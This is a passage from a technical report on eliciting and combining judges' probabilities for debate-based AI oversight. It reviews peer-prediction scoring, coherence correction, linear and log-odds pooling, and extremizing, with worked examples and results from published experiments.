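In 2004 Dražen Prelec published a method called Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the developer to know those numbers. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the other judges will give each verdict. Judges score higher if their verdict is more common than predicted, and if their predictions are accurate. For example, if 40% of judges say "false" but the average prediction was 25%, those who said "false" gain ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for their verdict. The others' verdict was less common than predicted, so they lose ln(0.75/0.60),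 or 0.22.

The method rewards honesty because people's own evidence affects what they expect others to say. In the earlier example, a judge whose evidence points to "false" expects 55% of the others to say "false", while a judge with the opposite evidence expects only 30%. The first judge can therefore expect "false" to be more common than the average prediction, even if it is the minority view. The argument assumes that there are many judges and that they shared the same beliefs before seeing their evidence. As in peer prediction, honesty is best only if the others are honest.

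Bayesian truth serum has done better at encouraging honesty than at measuring accuracy. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study by Frank and others found that it made people more honest in online surveys. But when Liu and Chen compared its scores with people's performance on seven sets of questions, the scores generally did not rank people correctly. Liu and Chen acknowledge that some of the comparison may be unfair because the scores use a different scale. Another drawback for subclaims is that the method rewards an honest choice between answers and uses the predicted percentages only to encourage that honesty, so a developer who wanted a judge's probability would have to offer ranges such as "0.8 to 0.9" as the possible answers.

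### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring compares each judge's probability with another estimate, called the proxy, instead of the truth. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) use the squared difference as the score and prove that it is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the proxy equals the true probability on average. The proxy can be wrong on every subclaim, provided its errors average to zero.

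Their proxy was the average of all the forecasts on a question, moved away from 0.5 because averages tend to be too close to it. They tested it on a year of Good Judgment Project data, which covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions about world events. They compared pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. They used proxy scores on up to 30 of those questions to pick the better forecaster in each pair, then checked the choice against actual outcomes on 30 others.

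With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better. An outcome is always 0 or 1, so a forecaster who gives exaggerated probabilities can easily score well on a few questions by luck. Scoring against a proxy such as 0.8 reduces the effect of luck.

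The experiment did not test whether proxy scoring makes people honest, because it did not pay forecasters according to their proxy scores. The forecasters' average was also already fairly accurate. The extremized average was one of the best simple ways to combine this group's forecasts, but a developer can't assume that a panel's average judgement on disputed subclaims will be as good.

### Reciprocal scoring

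*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the median forecast of the other team. If people expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

There are other equilibria. In the researchers' example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no forecaster would gain by changing alone. The careful answer is the only equilibrium if all three know that at least one of them will always work hard, and believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

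Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster might hide a sincere belief to score better. If she thinks the other team is too optimistic, she has an incentive to predict an optimistic answer. They propose recruiting people with strong records to prevent this, but those records come from questions with known answers, so this relies on the same assumption as seeding. A forecaster also has an incentive to ignore evidence that she thinks the other team has missed. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. With a panel of five, the chance is 59%. Reciprocal scoring could therefore discourage a judge from reporting the subtle flaws that a debate is supposed to expose.

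The researchers ran a randomised experiment in which 1,284 people predicted ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy against the actual outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In a third, accuracy did not affect the prizes. The table shows the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

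| Prizes depended on | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error over all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Match with superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, rewarding participants for predicting superforecasters' judgements worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting outcomes (p = 0.40), and both worked better than a random prize. On the second, it worked slightly worse than rewarding them for predicting outcomes (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict a group they expect to be accurate, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring among ordinary judges, since participants were predicting superforecasters and not each other.

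The experiment doesn't show that the method produces calibrated probabilities either. For each quantity, people estimated five percentiles, from the 5th (the value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th. The second measure adds up the squared distances between these five estimates and the outcome. Giving the same number five times would minimise this sum, so the measure rewards ranges that are too narrow.

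*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests using reciprocal scoring for other things that are hard to score objectively, such as how insightful an explanation is. A developer might similarly ask judges to predict how other judges will rate the link between a subclaim and the main claim.

### Self-resolving markets

In the methods above, the other judge may know no more than the person being scored. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead compare each judge with somebody who has seen more evidence:

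1. Judges arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities, and state their own.
2. After each judge, a random draw decides whether the market ends.
3. When it ends, the last few judges receive a fixed fee.
4. Every other judge is paid according to how much closer they brought the probability to the final one.

If the final probability is $r$, a judge who changes the probability from $q_0$ to $q$ earns

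$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

A judge who raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.19 if the final probability is 0.9 and loses 0.20 if it is 0.5. Judges don't know when they answer whether they will be among the last few to do so, so they all have a reason to try.

The judges who report between a given judge and the last one prevent manipulation. If the next judge were always the last, a judge could score better by exaggerating, because the next judge would take the exaggeration as evidence. Confident agreement also scores higher than uncertain agreement, which adds to the incentive to exaggerate. When many more judges with independent evidence follow, one judge's report has little effect on the final probability, and the judge's own belief is the best prediction of it.

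The number of people needed depends on how informative their evidence is. If judges' evidence points to "true" for 80% of true subclaims and 30% of false ones, the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues derive shows that 32 further judges per subclaim are enough to guarantee that the final probability a judge expects is within 0.01 of their own belief. Fewer might be enough in practice because the bound covers the worst case.

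Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the judges are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given whether the subclaim is true. If all the judges repeat the same number, nobody improves on the previous report and the scored judges earn nothing, so this agreement is less attractive than honesty.

Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested their market with people, and they describe experiments on related methods as few and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results of attempts to replicate earlier studies. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The review does not count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected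 to be paid according to the results. It also likens a market that pays out on its own final price to a bubble, since nothing ties the price to the truth. In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, the final judge receives a fixed fee and has no reason to push the price either way, but the price will still be wrong if the judges' evidence misleads them all.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

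Suppose every judge gives each subclaim in a set a probability of 0.9, and 60% of the subclaims are true. If 90% had been true, the judges' reports would have been the same. A method that uses only the reports would give the same scores in both cases, so it cannot distinguish calibrated judges from judges who are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Adding more judges who say 0.9 doesn't help. The theories behind these methods exclude this possibility by assuming that judges' mistakes are independent or that judges start from the same correct beliefs. These assumptions are risky in a debate because the prover can look for subclaims that mislead everybody.

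Peer scoring can also penalise the one judge who is right. In the table, one judge reports 0.6 and the others report 0.9. The last column uses Witkowski and colleagues' proxy, which turns an average of 0.9 into about 0.99.

| Report | Average squared error against the truth | Squared error against the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Reciprocal scoring would also favour 0.9, since that is the other team's median. In a self-resolving market, a judge who lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would lose about 0.23 if later judges moved it back. Developers can still check a judge's own probabilities for contradictions, which show that something is wrong even when nobody knows the answer. However, judges who share a mistake may still be consistent.

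Judges can also agree without having thought about the question. Liu and Chen's method recognises when every judge says "true" to everything, and gives a score of zero. But suppose every judge says "true" only when a subclaim cites a number, which happens 70% of the time. The rate at which one judge says "true", two judges both say it, and three judges all say it will then be 70% in each case. If we assume most subclaims are true, the only solution to the method's three equations is that 70% of subclaims are true and no judge makes mistakes. The same would happen if all the judges copied their verdicts from one AI assistant.

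UK AISI asks whether developers could improve AI training by giving less weight to less calibrated human raters. If a developer measured calibration by agreement, the judge who said 0.6 in the table would get the least weight, and the AI would learn even more from the raters who were wrong.

A small random sample of expert reviews can reveal a large shared mistake. Suppose experts with error rates of 0.1 review 100 independent subclaims that the judges gave a probability of 0.9, and accept 58 of them. Correcting for the experts' error rates gives an estimate that 60% are true, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 72%. This is far below 90%, so the developer would know that the judges were overconfident, unless the experts had made unusually many mistakes on these subclaims.

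## Correcting a set of probabilities that contradict one another

If a judge gives a subclaim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the two numbers contradict each other. Replacing them with the closest numbers that obey the laws of probability removes the contradiction and always lowers the total squared error, though often by very little.

### The laws that link subclaims

Judges can't contradict themselves by giving separate probabilities to logically unrelated subclaims. In the warehouse case, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 are consistent, and so are any other four numbers between 0 and 1. A contradiction can appear only when the judge also gives a probability for something that depends on those subclaims, such as a negation or a combination. The most useful laws are these:

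- The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. So do the probabilities of several claims if exactly one of them must be true.
- "A and B" is no more probable than A, and no more probable than B.
- "A and B" is at least as probable as the sum of the two probabilities minus 1. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.8, both are true with a probability of at least 0.7.
- The probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B".

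Hess and Levine (2024) point out in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that some of these laws fix one probability exactly when the other probabilities are given, while the rest only set limits. For example, the probability that all four warehouse subclaims are true can be anything from 0 to 0.6, so a judge who says 0.3 is coherent and one who says 0.65 is not.

Multiplication is not among these laws, because multiplying the probabilities of two subclaims gives the probability of both only when the subclaims are independent. A judge who gives 0.9 to each of two subclaims and 0.85 to both together, rather than 0.81, has not made a mistake, since the judge may think that the two tend to be true or false together.

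### Finding the nearest coherent set

Coherentizing means replacing a judge's probabilities with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Osherson and Vardi (2006) used this method in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* to reconcile a panel's estimates, but it works equally well for one person.

A judge who gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation has assigned a total of 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. The smallest correction takes 0.1 from each, giving 0.6 and 0.4. In effect, the judge has estimated the claim's probability twice, once directly as 0.7 and once through the negation as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the correction averages the two estimates. If the random errors in the two answers are independent and equally large, averaging halves the variance of the random error.

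Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.65 to "A and B". The combination cannot be more probable than A, so the correction moves both to their midpoint, 0.625. B stays at 0.7 because it was not part of the contradiction.

A developer may already know whether some of the claims are true. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* describes a version of the method that holds certain probabilities fixed while it adjusts the rest. If an expert confirms A, for instance, "A and B" must be as probable as B, so estimates of 0.7 and 0.65 both become 0.675.

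### Why the total error always falls

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that gets a better total score however the facts turn out. They credit the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with starting this line of work in 1974, using squared error. The table shows this for the first example.

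| | Total squared error for 0.7 and 0.5 | Total squared error for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The claim is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The reason is geometric. On a graph with the claim's probability on one axis and the negation's on the other, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), where the claim is true, to (0, 1), where it is false. The judge's point (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either end is greater from the judge's point than from (0.6, 0.4) by 0.02, the squared distance between the two points.

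With more claims, the coherent sets fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of true and false. Moving from outside the shape to its nearest point brings one closer to every corner. Hess and Levine state the theorem with a minimum gain, which for squared error is

$$\sum_i (q_i-o_i)^2-\sum_i (q_i^*-o_i)^2\;\ge\;\sum_i (q_i-q_i^*)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the stated probability, $q_i^*$ is the corrected one, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The guaranteed gain is the squared size of the correction, so correcting a small contradiction brings only a tiny gain. In the second example, the total error falls by only 0.00125 in three of the four possible cases, and by 0.051 in the fourth, where A is true and B is false.

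The theorem applies to the total error, so the error on a single judgement can still rise. If the claim in the first example is true, changing 0.7 to 0.6 raises the squared error on the claim from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error on the negation falls by slightly more. A developer who asks about the negation as a check, and then uses only the claim's probability, is not guaranteed any improvement.

The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule, but each rule has its own measure of distance, and the corrections can differ greatly. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give the example of Chris, a judge who assigns 0.95 to one claim, 0 to a second and 0.60 to both together. With squared distance, the last two numbers both become 0.30. With the logarithmic score's distance, any move away from a stated 0 counts as infinitely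 far, so both become 0. The logarithmic correction is better if Chris had good grounds for ruling out the second claim, but if the 0 was careless, it carries that mistake over to the probability of both claims together.

### What coherentizing leaves uncorrected

A judge can be coherent but badly calibrated. The judges in the earlier example gave 0.9 to subclaims that were true only 60% of the time. If they also give 0.1 to the negations, coherentizing leaves their probabilities unchanged. Asking about negations reveals a bias towards "yes", but not overconfidence.

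Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.70 for a claim. The judge is overconfident, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, and also leans towards accepting any statement presented, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds. The judge then gives about 0.83 to the claim and 0.27 to its negation. These add up to 1.10, the same as the average Friedman found when he gave different officials opposite versions of a statement. Coherentizing changes the probabilities to 0.78 and 0.22. This cancels the lean, which raised both probabilities, but leaves the overconfidence, which pushed them in opposite directions. Removing the overconfidence would require a record of subclaims with known answers.

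Removing the bias could still be worthwhile in prover-estimator debate, where even a small bias can outweigh the reward for honesty. When judges accept a claim more often if it is worded cheerfully than if it is worded gloomily, a protocol could ask them about both wordings and average the answers, so that the prover no longer gained by choosing the wording. But a developer can only correct contradictions between questions that somebody has thought to ask.

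### Experiments on coherentizing

People often give probabilities that need this correction. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave a coherent set of answers, though coherent sets close to their answers existed. An earlier study, *Probability bootstrapping* (1997), found in two subject areas that coherent approximations were closer to the observed frequencies than the original judgements were. According to Predd and colleagues, Osherson and Vardi also found improvements on several measures of accuracy in experiments on real forecasts.

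The theorem guarantees some improvement in the total squared error, and experiments can measure how large it is. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 UK intelligence analysts an invented case about a detainee from a region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of these characteristics the detainee had, and then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

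The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.54 among analysts who used whatever approach they liked and 1.77 among those who had just been trained in a technique that intelligence organisations recommend for comparing hypotheses. When the same analysts gave one probability that the detainee came from a friendly tribe and another that he came from a hostile tribe, the two added up to about 1. This fits other evidence that people give a possibility more total probability when it is divided into parts. Checking that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 can therefore miss inconsistencies that would appear if the possibilities were divided further.

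Mandel and colleagues calculated the correct probabilities for the four tribes as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. The table gives the average absolute difference between these and each set of answers. The last two rows show the difference that would result from giving every tribe 0.25 and from repeating each tribe's share of the population.

| Answers | As given | Coherentized |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 | 0.21 |
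| Individual analysts | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 50 analysts | – | 0.09 |
| 0.25 for every tribe | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Share of the population | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Coherentizing reduced the analysts' error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers brought the reduction to 61%. Coherentizing reduced the error of random numbers by about as much. Most of the improvement came from shrinking numbers that were too big, which requires no knowledge of the tribes. Even after correction, the typical analyst did slightly worse than somebody who gave each tribe the same probability, and the average of all 50 analysts was about as accurate as the population shares they were given at the start.

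The study provides weaker evidence about which correction is best. Dividing each number by the total, a cruder method, gave an error of 0.13, slightly lower than the 0.15 from the nearest coherent set. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that coherentizing improves on the original answers. Mandel and colleagues caution that their study had only one set of correct answers and wasn't designed to compare methods. The correct answers also assume that the 12 characteristics are unrelated within each tribe, which the case did not state.

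### Weighting people by their coherence

Contradictions may also show whose answers deserve more trust. One formula gives each judge a weight of $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the judge's probabilities and the nearest coherent set. A coherent judge gets a weight of 1. An analyst who said 0.5 for each of the four tribes, perhaps meaning "I don't know", would have a $d$ of 0.5 and a weight of about 0.08. The same analyst would get a weight of 1 for answering 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, because those two probabilities are coherent.

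*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports two studies in which coherentizing and weighting together improved on a simple average by up to 30%. The participants, 58 psychology students, judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates by about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Coherentizing was more accurate when judges were also weighted by their likely credibility.

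Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers to find out why weighting helps. They coherentized every answer first, so that any further gain had to come from the weights. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4%. It helped more when a topic's four statements were separated by statements from all the other topics than when students saw the four in a row. Coherence is a better sign of knowledge when the statements are separated, because a student who is guessing will probably have forgotten the earlier numbers 60 questions later. When the statements appear together, that student can use arithmetic to keep the numbers consistent, just as a student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers in either order.

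The gain of 21.4% may overstate the benefit for calibration. It came from a formula that gave almost all the weight to the most coherent judges, who were often also certain. A student who says 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "one or the other" is coherent, but so is a student who is equally certain that it was Aldrin. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that such confident mistakes can be damaging. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration, so some of the gain may reflect bolder answers. Karvetski and colleagues based their figure on the Brier score, which does not reward exaggeration.

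Coherence on one topic is a weak predictor of accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small if the statements were spaced out and almost absent if they were not. A developer therefore can't expect to find good judges by giving applicants a general test of coherence. The linked questions have to be about the subclaim itself, so the developer has to ask each judge several questions for every answer needed.

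Weighting did not help with the UK analysts either, and did slightly worse than a simple average. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this is because the analysts' task supplied all the relevant information, so coherence could not indicate who knew more. Judges in a debate might be an intermediate case, since they all read the same arguments but bring different knowledge to them.

### When there are many subclaims

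Computing an exact correction can become impractical as the number of subclaims grows. The general method assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and 30 subclaims have more than a billion combinations. Even checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent can require determining whether a collection of logical statements can all be true together, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

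Some common argument structures are much easier. If the main claim is true exactly when all of its $n$ subclaims are, its probability only has to be no higher than that of any subclaim and no lower than the sum of the subclaims' probabilities minus $n-1$. A computer can handle thousands of such limits.

For more complicated sets, Predd and colleagues correct small groups of related claims one after another, and repeat until the probabilities stop changing. This was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on real forecasts, but it can miss contradictions that involve more claims than any one group contains. Suppose at most one of three explanations for the fire can be true, and a judge gives each a probability of 0.5. Each pair adds up to 1, which is allowed, so a method that checked only pairs would miss that all three add up to 1.5. The nearest coherent set gives each explanation a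 probability of one third.

### Contradictions worth keeping, and links that are wrong

A contradiction can be useful evidence. Suppose a judge gives each of an argument's ten steps a probability of 0.95, but gives the main claim, which is true exactly when all ten steps are, only 0.3. The steps imply a probability of at least 0.5 for the main claim, even if they are not independent. The judge may have overrated the steps, or may rightly suspect a flaw without being able to locate it. Coherentizing lowers every step to about 0.93 and raises the main claim to about 0.32. This makes the numbers consistent, but lowering every step equally doesn't help anyone find a flaw. It would be better to show the judge the contradiction, or send the argument to an expert, before correcting the numbers.

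Coherentizing also requires the logical links between claims to be described correctly. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to the claim that the panel started the fire and 0.3 to the claim that a heater did, leaving 0.2 for arson. A developer who believes that the panel and the heater are the only possibilities will change these to 0.6 and 0.4. If either one started the fire, the total squared error falls by 0.02, as the theorem guarantees. But if the cause was arson, the error rises from 0.34 to 0.52. A dishonest prover who divides a claim into subclaims could gain from this by leaving out a possibility, because the correction would then shift the probability the judge had left for it onto the remaining possibilities.

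## Combining the probabilities of several judges

A developer who asks several judges about the same subclaim has to combine their answers into a single probability. One way is to average them, which statisticians call linear pooling. If the judges are calibrated and know different things, the average will not be extreme enough.

Suppose two judges assess a large set of subclaims, half of which are true. Each judge sees a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and so gives every subclaim a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. Both judges are perfectly calibrated. When both say 0.8, the average is 0.8, but about 94% of those subclaims are true, because two independent pieces of evidence are seldom both wrong.

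*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one forecast gets some weight. The terms in Yates's decomposition help explain why. A calibrated judge's probabilities have a variance equal to their covariance with the outcomes, which is 0.09 for each judge in the example. Averaging leaves the covariance at 0.09, but the judges' disagreements partly cancel, which lowers the variance to 0.061, so the averages are less spread out than they should be. Ranjan and Gneiting propose correcting the average with a curve fitted to past results.

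### Four ways to pool three judges

Suppose three judges give a subclaim probabilities of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. Their log-odds are 0.85, 1.10 and 1.39.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.75 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.75 |
| Average the log-odds and double the result | 0.90 |
| Add the log-odds | 0.97 |

Averaging the probabilities is right if only one judge's answer should be trusted and the developer has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers two experts who say 10% and 1%. If each is equally likely to be the one worth trusting, the probability is 5.5%, whereas averaging the log-odds would give 3.2%.

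Averaging the log-odds is right if the judges have the same evidence and differ only because of random errors that are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by a given amount. Averaging the probabilities gives almost the same result when the judges nearly agree, but a different one when somebody gives a probability near 0 or 1. Averaging the log-odds also lets a judge who says exactly 0 overrule everybody else.

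Adding the log-odds is right if each judge has separate evidence and half of all such subclaims are true. It amounts to multiplying the odds, here 7/3 × 3 × 4, or 28 to 1. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, give the general formula for $n$ judges with probabilities $r_i$, where $\pi$ is the share of such subclaims that are true:

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^{n-1}\prod_{i}\frac{1-r_i}{r_i}}$$

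Depending on the share $\pi$ of subclaims that are true, the combined probability can be below 0.5 even when every judge gives a probability above 0.5. If 90% of such subclaims are true and the judges know this, a judge who says 0.8 must have seen evidence against the subclaim. The formula then combines 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 into 0.26.

Doubling the average log-odds is a compromise for judges whose evidence partly overlaps. It is a form of extremizing, which moves a pooled probability away from 0.5 because averaging leaves it too close to 0.5. The right amount of extremizing depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

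### The effective number of judges

If $n$ judges make equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $c$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

judges with unrelated errors. Ten judges with $c$ = 0.3 count as 2.7. A hundred count as 3.26, and no panel, however large, can count as more than 1/$c$, or 3.33.

Suppose each judge's estimate is typically 0.15 away from the probability that the evidence warrants. Averaging ten judges with unrelated errors would reduce this error to 0.047. With $c$ = 0.3, averaging ten judges reduces it to 0.091, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it only to 0.082. That is still more than five times the honest payoff of 1/64 in the earlier two-round example of prover-estimator debate.

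The effective number also gives the right amount of extremizing in a simple model. Suppose half of the subclaims are true, each judge is calibrated, and the judges' log-odds are normally distributed, with one mean for true subclaims and another for false ones. Then the best pooled log-odds are the judges' average log-odds multiplied by the effective number of judges. For three judges, the multiplier is 3 if their errors are unrelated, 2 if $c$ is 0.25, and 1 if their errors are identical.

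Judges in a debate all read the same arguments, so $c$ could be high. To measure it, a developer needs subclaims with known answers, because judges who agree may all be making the same mistake. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, points out that a prover's pieces of evidence can similarly share a hidden flaw that checking each piece separately would not reveal.

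### Evidence for extremizing

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) tested extremizing on 80 questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise. They then pooled each group's forecasts and looked for the multiplier of the pooled log-odds that gave the best average Brier score.

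| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor to fit the same questions on which they measured it.

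"Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme" argues that extremizing, or moving a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1, corrects for two effects. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 0.5, but not the median. Second, sensible forecasters allow for evidence they have not seen. Somebody who says 0.6 might be much more confident after hearing what the other forecasters know, and the pooled forecast should reflect everybody's evidence. This second effect would explain why the median also needed extremizing, and why the less expert groups needed more of it.

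Judges who have read the same debate have less unseen evidence to allow for, so their average may need little extremizing. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the average of a team of superforecasters often needs very little extremizing or none, because the team's forecasts tend to converge. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were overconfident.

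*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, compares several rules on 899 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.138, averaging the log-odds gave 0.130, and multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 gave 0.126. The best of the simple rules scored 0.120. It moved the average away from 0.36 instead of 0.5, because 36% of the questions turned out "yes". The post acknowledges that a forecaster would not have known this figure in advance.

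The factor in that rule came from a theoretical result instead of a fit to the data. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for the factor that does best in the worst case, when an adversary decides what each expert knows. They assume that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's. With many experts, their recommended factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. They also prove that no fixed factor can do well both when experts have the same evidence and when their evidence is independent. Their theorem concerns estimates of quantities. In the post's notes, Neyman questions how well it carries over to log-odds and recommends deriving the factor from data.

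### How many known answers a factor needs

Eighty questions are too few to fit an extremizing factor precisely. Baron and colleagues report how much the factor of 2.43 varied when they left out one question at a time, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.6 to 3.3. An average of 0.75 becomes 0.85 at the lower limit and 0.97 at the upper limit.

Ville Satopää and colleagues fitted a similar factor in 2014. Lin and Chen report that the study used 69 questions. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum comment on what appears to be the same study, gives a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the factor.

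The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If subclaims behaved like Baron and colleagues' questions, a developer would need about 400 subclaims with known answers to estimate the factor to within 0.4, and about 1,600 to estimate it to within 0.2. Even with 1,600, an average of 0.75 could become anything from 0.92 to 0.95. Subclaims from the same argument are often true or false together, so the developer would need more than these numbers.

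A single factor is still much easier to learn than the best possible pooling rule. Lin and Chen prove that the number of past cases needed to learn the best rule grows exponentially with the number of judges. If each judge's evidence can take ten forms, adding one judge multiplies the minimum number of cases by about ten. But when the judges' evidence is independent given the truth, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many judges there are, because the only unknown in the formula above is $\pi$.

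### Weighting judges by their record

Giving better judges more weight can help, if the developer knows who they are. Suppose one judge's typical error is 0.1, another's is 0.2, and the errors are unrelated. A simple average of their probabilities has a typical error of 0.11, worse than the better judge alone. Giving the better judge 80% of the weight reduces the error to 0.09. But if the developer misidentifies the better judge from a short test and gives the worse one 80%, the error rises to 0.16.

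Lin and Chen report that weighting experts by past accuracy has improved pooled forecasts, but that more sophisticated methods have often done worse than a plain average. Researchers call the second finding the forecast combination puzzle. A common explanation is that the studies had too little data, and another is that past questions differed from future ones.

Instead of changing the weights, one can correct each judge's probabilities before pooling them. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several orders of correcting and pooling. The best of the simpler models recalibrated the individual judgements and then averaged the log-odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. Allowing for differences between individuals raised the improvement only to 28.2%, so a developer with short records for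 each judge might lose little by using one correction for all of them.

### Weighting by stated confidence

UK AISI asks whether developers could improve AI training by giving less weight to choices that raters are less confident about. Averaging log-odds already does something like this, because an answer of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and an answer of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Baron and colleagues found that weighting forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question, and giving no weight to those who rated themselves lowest, also improved scores.

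Overconfident judges can get the most influence, so their probabilities have to be corrected before they are weighted. Suppose two judges say 0.6 and a third says 0.01. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.22. If the third judge is wrong 20% of the time at that level of confidence, as people in the early experiments were when they claimed certainty, the 0.01 should be 0.2, and the pooled figure should be 0.45.

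### The surprisingly popular answer

When most judges are wrong, a minority may know the right answer and expect most others to get it wrong. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such minorities. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts the others' verdicts, as in Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. The group's answer is the verdict that is more common than the judges predicted, even if most of them rejected it.

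Suppose half of a set of subclaims are true, and the arguments for them are so persuasive that judges say "true" to 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. A majority vote accepts every subclaim. Judges who know these percentages should expect 78% of the others to say "true" if they said "true" themselves, and 66% if they said "false". The table shows the result in a large group.

| | Share who say "true" | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
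|---|---|---|---|
| The subclaim is true | 90% | 77% | True |
| The subclaim is false | 60% | 73% | False |

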